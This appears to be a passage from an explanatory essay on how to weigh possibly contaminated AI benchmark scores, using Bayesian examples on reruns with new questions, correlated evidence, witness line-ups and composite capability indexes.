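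The experiments used small open models, and larger ones may memorise more, but the testers could also see the probability the models assigned to each word, which companies often don't reveal for their best models. A review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, as described by Landgrebe and Smith, concluded that no method is reliable across different kinds of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith have a stake in that conclusion, because they argue that human-like artificial intelligence is impossible and that high scores are no evidence against their view. But they accept that a compromised benchmark doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

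If the chemistry company's model went through a lot of reinforcement learning, the order test might detect only a tenth of the companies that trained on the problems. Its hit rate would then be 7%. A negative result would have a strength of 99/93 and lower q from 20% to 19%.

### Is a rerun on new questions worth the cost?

The alternative is to retest the model on new problems the company has never seen. The evaluator then doesn't have to find out what happened in training, but good new problems are expensive. Whether they are worth the expense depends on how the evaluator will use the result.

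Suppose she works for a laboratory that is considering buying a licence for the chemistry model. If the laboratory buys, it will gain $400,000 if the model is capable and lose $200,000 if it isn't, so it should buy only if the probability that the model is capable is above one third. After the company's announcement she puts that probability at 15%, so without further evidence she would advise against buying.

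She gives the model about an 8% chance of another high score on new problems. If it gets one, her probability that it is capable rises to 90% and the laboratory should buy, with an expected gain of about $339,000. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 8% and the laboratory shouldn't buy. The rerun is therefore worth about 8.3% of $339,000, or $28,000, and she should pay for it if it costs less than that.

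*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) allowed each AI system $300 per problem on a set of very hard mathematics problems. At that rate, a run on 50 new chemistry problems would cost up to $15,000. If the laboratory can get the problems written and checked for $200 each, the total is $25,000 and the rerun is just worth it, but at $500 each the total rises to $40,000 and it isn't. Problems as hard as FrontierMath's would probably cost far more to write.

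Her colleague, who started with a 50% prior, would pay nothing for the same rerun. He already puts the probability that the model is capable at 77%, and a low score on the new problems would reduce this only to 63%, so he would buy the licence either way. The evaluator shouldn't pay for the question-order test either, because neither result would change the laboratory's decision. A negative result with a strength of 1.5 would raise her probability that the model is capable from 15% to 19%, which is still too low to justify buying, and a positive result would lower it.

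The rerun would be worth more with a better test. On the test assumed here, a capable model fails to get a high score half the time. If a longer test with a lower pass mark passed 90% of capable models and 3% of incapable ones, it would be worth about $49,000 to her. The value also grows with the stakes, so if the gains and losses were ten times as large, she could justify spending ten times as much.

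Several buyers could share the cost of writing the problems, and running other companies' models on them would show how hard they are. But each run may expose the problems a little more. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on OpenAI's ChatGPT website. When it tested a DeepSeek model, it could keep the problems safe by using another company's servers, because the model's weights are public. This isn't possible with a model that only its developer can run.

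Questions that nobody has answered can't leak in this way. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. We can't tell from that score whether Astra's 98% on FrontierMath was inflated, because these conjectures are much harder than FrontierMath's problems. To measure inflation, an evaluator needs new questions that are about as hard as the old ones, and someone has to know the answers.

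## Do several doubtful scores add up to a reliable one?

New questions are expensive, but developers usually publish more than one score. Suppose the chemistry company announces that its model also got a high score on a second benchmark, which tests the same ability and is just as hard. The company had access to this benchmark too, so the evaluator again estimates a 20% probability that it was compromised. How much the second score helps depends on whether the same thing could have compromised both benchmarks.

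### Two high scores

First suppose that the benchmarks could be compromised only separately. The one-score formula gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3 for each, which multiply to about 11. Two high scores then raise the probability that the model is capable from 5% to 37%.

Now suppose that a single cause would compromise both. For example, the company may have bought practice data that contains the answers to both benchmarks. There is a 20% chance that this happened and an 80% chance that both tests are clean. The probabilities of two high scores are:

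- for a capable model, 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.200 + 0.128 = 0.328
- for an incapable model, 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.00008 + 0.128 ≈ 0.128

The combined likelihood ratio is about 2.6, lower than the 3.3 from a single score. The second high score therefore lowers the evaluator's probability from 15% to 12%.

This happens because a compromised pair of tests yields two high scores 64% of the time, while a capable model gets two high scores on clean tests only 25% of the time. The second score makes luck an even less likely explanation, but luck was already unlikely. The remaining explanations are ability and a compromise, and a compromise predicts the second score better. Her probability that the tests were compromised rises from 85% to 93%. More high scores make the difference larger:

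| Number of high scores | Capable, if each test could be compromised only separately | Capable, if one cause would compromise all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | 66% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 7% |

If a shared cause would give the model both answer keys, a mixed result would be stronger evidence that the model is capable than two high scores. If the model scored high on the first benchmark but below 60% on the second, the evaluator would put the probability that it is capable at 23%. This is because a capable model often scores below 60%, while a model with both answer keys rarely does.

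The fall from 15% to 12% depends on treating a capable model's two clean results as unrelated, which may be too harsh. A model that scores high on one clean test is probably well above the minimum for "capable", so it should do well on the next one too. If its chance of a second high score is 80% instead of 50%, the combined ratio is 3.5, and the second score raises her estimate very slightly. The second score lowers her estimate only if that chance is below about 75%. Under either assumption, it changes her estimate very little.

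### Too many witnesses

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the general version of this result. It considers a procedure that usually gives noisy but informative answers and occasionally fails in a way that affects every answer. Even if such a failure is rare, a long run of unanimous answers can make it the best explanation, and confidence in the conclusion then falls.

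One of their examples is a police line-up. Before any witness sees it, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair line-up, a witness picks him 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent, figures based on an experiment with a staged crime. But one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. Every witness then has a 90% chance of picking him whether or not he did it. If all the witnesses pick him, the probability that he is guilty is:

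| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Three unanimous witnesses are therefore more convincing than ten, and no number of unanimous witnesses raises the probability of guilt to 95%. Thirteen witnesses who all pick the suspect provide hardly any evidence about his guilt. But if ten of the thirteen pick him and three do not, the same assumptions put the probability of guilt at about 98%, because a biased line-up would very rarely produce three dissenters.

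Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish rule under which a court of 23 judges could not sentence a defendant to death if the judges were unanimous. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the sentence must wait until the next day in case someone finds a new point for the defence. The statistical argument still fits the rule, because unanimity suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial.

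Making the failure much rarer only delays the problem. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten are still less convincing than three. In another of the paper's examples, a computer checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that misses a non-prime at most one time in four. In theory, 64 repetitions reduce the risk of a mistake to one in 2^128. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and the paper estimates the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, so repeating the test more than about 21 times makes almost no difference.

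These results assume that the failure makes the answers worthless. If a biased procedure's answers still depend partly on the truth, confidence may fall for a while but eventually rises again as the answers accumulate. This matters for benchmarks because some compromises help capable models more than incapable ones. Suppose, as in an earlier variation of the chemistry example, that a compromised test gives a high score to 90% of capable models and 30% of incapable ones. Two high scores with a shared cause have a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 8.5 for one, and the evaluator's estimate rises from 31% to 51%. A second score is therefore more misleading when she is worried about leaked answers than when she is worried about hints or similar practice problems.

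### When does a different source beat a repeat?

Scientists generally prefer two different kinds of evidence to two pieces of the same kind. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. For unreliable sources, "varied" means that the sources don't share reasons for being wrong.

Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions, which they describe in their 2002 paper and their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose you think an old metal detector has a 20% chance of working. A working detector always beeps over metal and never elsewhere, while a broken one beeps at random on 20% of sweeps. If you sweep one spot twice and hear two beeps, the likelihood ratio in favour of metal is 7.25. A broken detector would beep both times only 4% of the time, so the second beep is good evidence that the detector works.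 If you instead hear one beep from each of two such detectors, the ratio is only about 5.1.

In their model, the repeat is stronger evidence whenever the chance that the source is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable source gives a negative report, is more than one half. Here that product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For the chemistry benchmarks it would be only 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, which is far too low for this exception to apply.

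Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom fail at random. A researcher who calculates a correlation twice from the same misleading data will get the same wrong answer both times. If the detector's switch has stuck so that it beeps constantly, a second beep is no evidence that it works. When Claveau replaces the random failures with a fixed bias, a second report from the same source adds no support, while a second source that is unreliable for separate reasons always adds some.

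His main example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Rerunning it with the same equipment would not have reassured anyone who suspected that the equipment was faulty. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos from CERN but a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The explanation turned out to be a fault in OPERA's detector.

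ICARUS was only partly independent, and Claveau finds that the thesis again has exceptions when sources can be partly independent. Making two sources slightly more independent can sometimes weaken the evidence. In his model, this happens only if one gives each source less than about an 18% chance of being reliable before seeing its result. The evaluator gives each benchmark an 80% chance, which is above that threshold.

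Bovens and Hartmann also describe a case that matches the chemistry example. A scientist uses one instrument to check two different predictions of a hypothesis, and both reports are positive. The second report can leave her less confident in the hypothesis than she was after the first, especially if she doubted the instrument to begin with, an unreliable instrument would tend to give positive reports, and the predictions often fail even when the hypothesis is true. The two benchmarks correspond to the predictions, and whatever could have compromised both benchmarks corresponds to the instrument. Benchmarks with different questions don't provide varied evidence if the same failure could have produced both scores.

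### What tests of AI models share

Benchmarks with different names and authors can share a lot. The table lists the most common links between them and the kind of second result that would avoid each one.

| What two tests may share | How it could raise both scores | A second result that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| A funder | The developer that paid for both has the questions or answers to both | A test by people who gave the developer no access |
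| The developer's practice data | The model has practised both styles of question | The same ability tested in an unfamiliar form |
| Web sources | Both sets of questions come from material the model has read | Questions based on unpublished or newer work |
| A harness | The developer adjusted its software until both scores rose | A run with a standard harness |
| The developer's own reporting | The developer chose which runs and which benchmarks to announce | An outsider's run, published whatever the result |

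OpenAI paid for both FrontierMath's main tiers and Tier 4, and had many of the answers to both. High scores on both from an OpenAI model are therefore far from independent evidence that the company's access made no difference. The versions of SWE-bench have different owners, but they all draw on public code.

Most pairs of tests share some risks and not others. Suppose the evaluator still gives each chemistry benchmark a 20% chance of being compromised, but half of that risk comes from a cause that would affect both. Two high scores then raise her estimate to 19%, only four points more than one score did. If only a quarter of the risk is shared, her estimate rises to 25%, compared with 37% if none is. Even a small shared risk makes a large difference because one shared cause is more likely to compromise both benchmarks than two separate causes are to coincide.

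### What a composite index can average away

Composite indexes combine many scores into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, is among the best known. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty and one for slope, which reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

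score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test.

An index like this is good at reducing errors that affect one benchmark at a time. As a rough example, suppose an index is the plain average of ten tests, each with a 20% chance of being inflated by 20 points. If the tests are inflated independently, there is about a 3% chance that five or more are, which would make the average at least 10 points too high. If a single cause would inflate all ten, the average has a 20% chance of being 20 points too high.

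Averaging still leaves an expected inflation of 4 points in both cases. When the tests are compromised separately, it only makes that inflation more predictable.

The fitted curve can correct for one kind of shared inflation. If every developer's models gained equally from practice on a popular benchmark, the fit would treat the benchmark as easier, and comparisons between models would hardly change. But if one developer practised for most of the benchmarks and its rivals did not, the fit would give its models higher capability estimates.

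The index can also show when a model does unexpectedly well on a single test. Claude models scored higher than their other results predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on coding, which seems likely. But a leak confined to SWE-bench Verified would also make that score higher than predicted. The index would not detect a leak that affected every benchmark, because all the scores would agree with one another.

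Agreement between benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that their scores are reliable. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, meaning that they put models in broadly similar orders. This is partly because the models span several years, and newer ones do better at almost everything. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests two explanations for the rest. Models may have some general ability, or companies may work on each domain separately, for example by obtaining training data for it, and make sure that every release improves on all of them. The two explanations imply very different performance in domains that no popular benchmark covers.

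There is some evidence that combining benchmarks removes quirks of individual ones. When Ho and colleagues used the combined measure to predict models' time horizons (the length of task a model can complete, as estimated by the research organisation METR), it explained 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have. This supports using the measure to summarise progress, but a trend over several years can be accurate even if one company's latest model is overrated.

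Some of the scores in the index come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards, and it requires at least four scores for each model. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for which the firm runs every test. This removes the effect of selective reporting by developers, but a model that has memorised the answers will still score too high. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which leads its index to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than the index suggests.

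Nor is the number of benchmarks a count of independent checks. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, their method would give it roughly double the weight, although nobody had learned anything new. Five public tests of bug-fixing could dominate an index in the same way. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and two of its researchers are among the authors. Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product, and anyone can inspect the code.)

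### Choosing the second result

An evaluator who already has one doubtful score should look for a second result that the same failure could not have produced. It can be smaller and noisier than the first. Suppose an outside chemist writes 20 new problems and tests the model herself, without giving the company any way to see them beforehand. With so few problems, luck plays a larger part, so we will assume that an incapable model passes 10% of the time instead of 1%. A capable model still passes half the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is only 5, a tenth of what a high score on a large clean benchmark would provide. If the model does well on the second test, the evaluator's estimate changes as follows:

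| Second result | Ratio if certainly clean | Combined ratio for both results | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 | 15% |
| Large benchmark, compromised by the same cause if at all | 50 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Large benchmark, compromised only separately | 50 | 11 | 37% |
| 20 new problems the company can't have seen | 5 | 17 | 47% |

The small test is better evidence than either large benchmark. It would still be better than the one with a separate possible cause as long as an incapable model passed less than 15% of the time. Even if the test were rather poor and an incapable model passed 25% of the time, a pass would put the evaluator at 26%, while another score with the same possible cause would bring her down to 12%.

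The second result she needs depends on what she suspects. If she thinks the company may have run the test many times and announced the best result, an outsider can rerun the same questions. If she suspects the model has memorised the answers, she needs new questions.

Sometimes a suitable result already exists. ARC Prize tested the December 2024 version of o3 on its own puzzles, where having the answers to FrontierMath could not have helped. Skill at these puzzles is weak evidence of skill at research mathematics, so o3's high score gave only modest support to OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath. But OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could not explain that score, whereas it could have explained another score on problems from the same collection.
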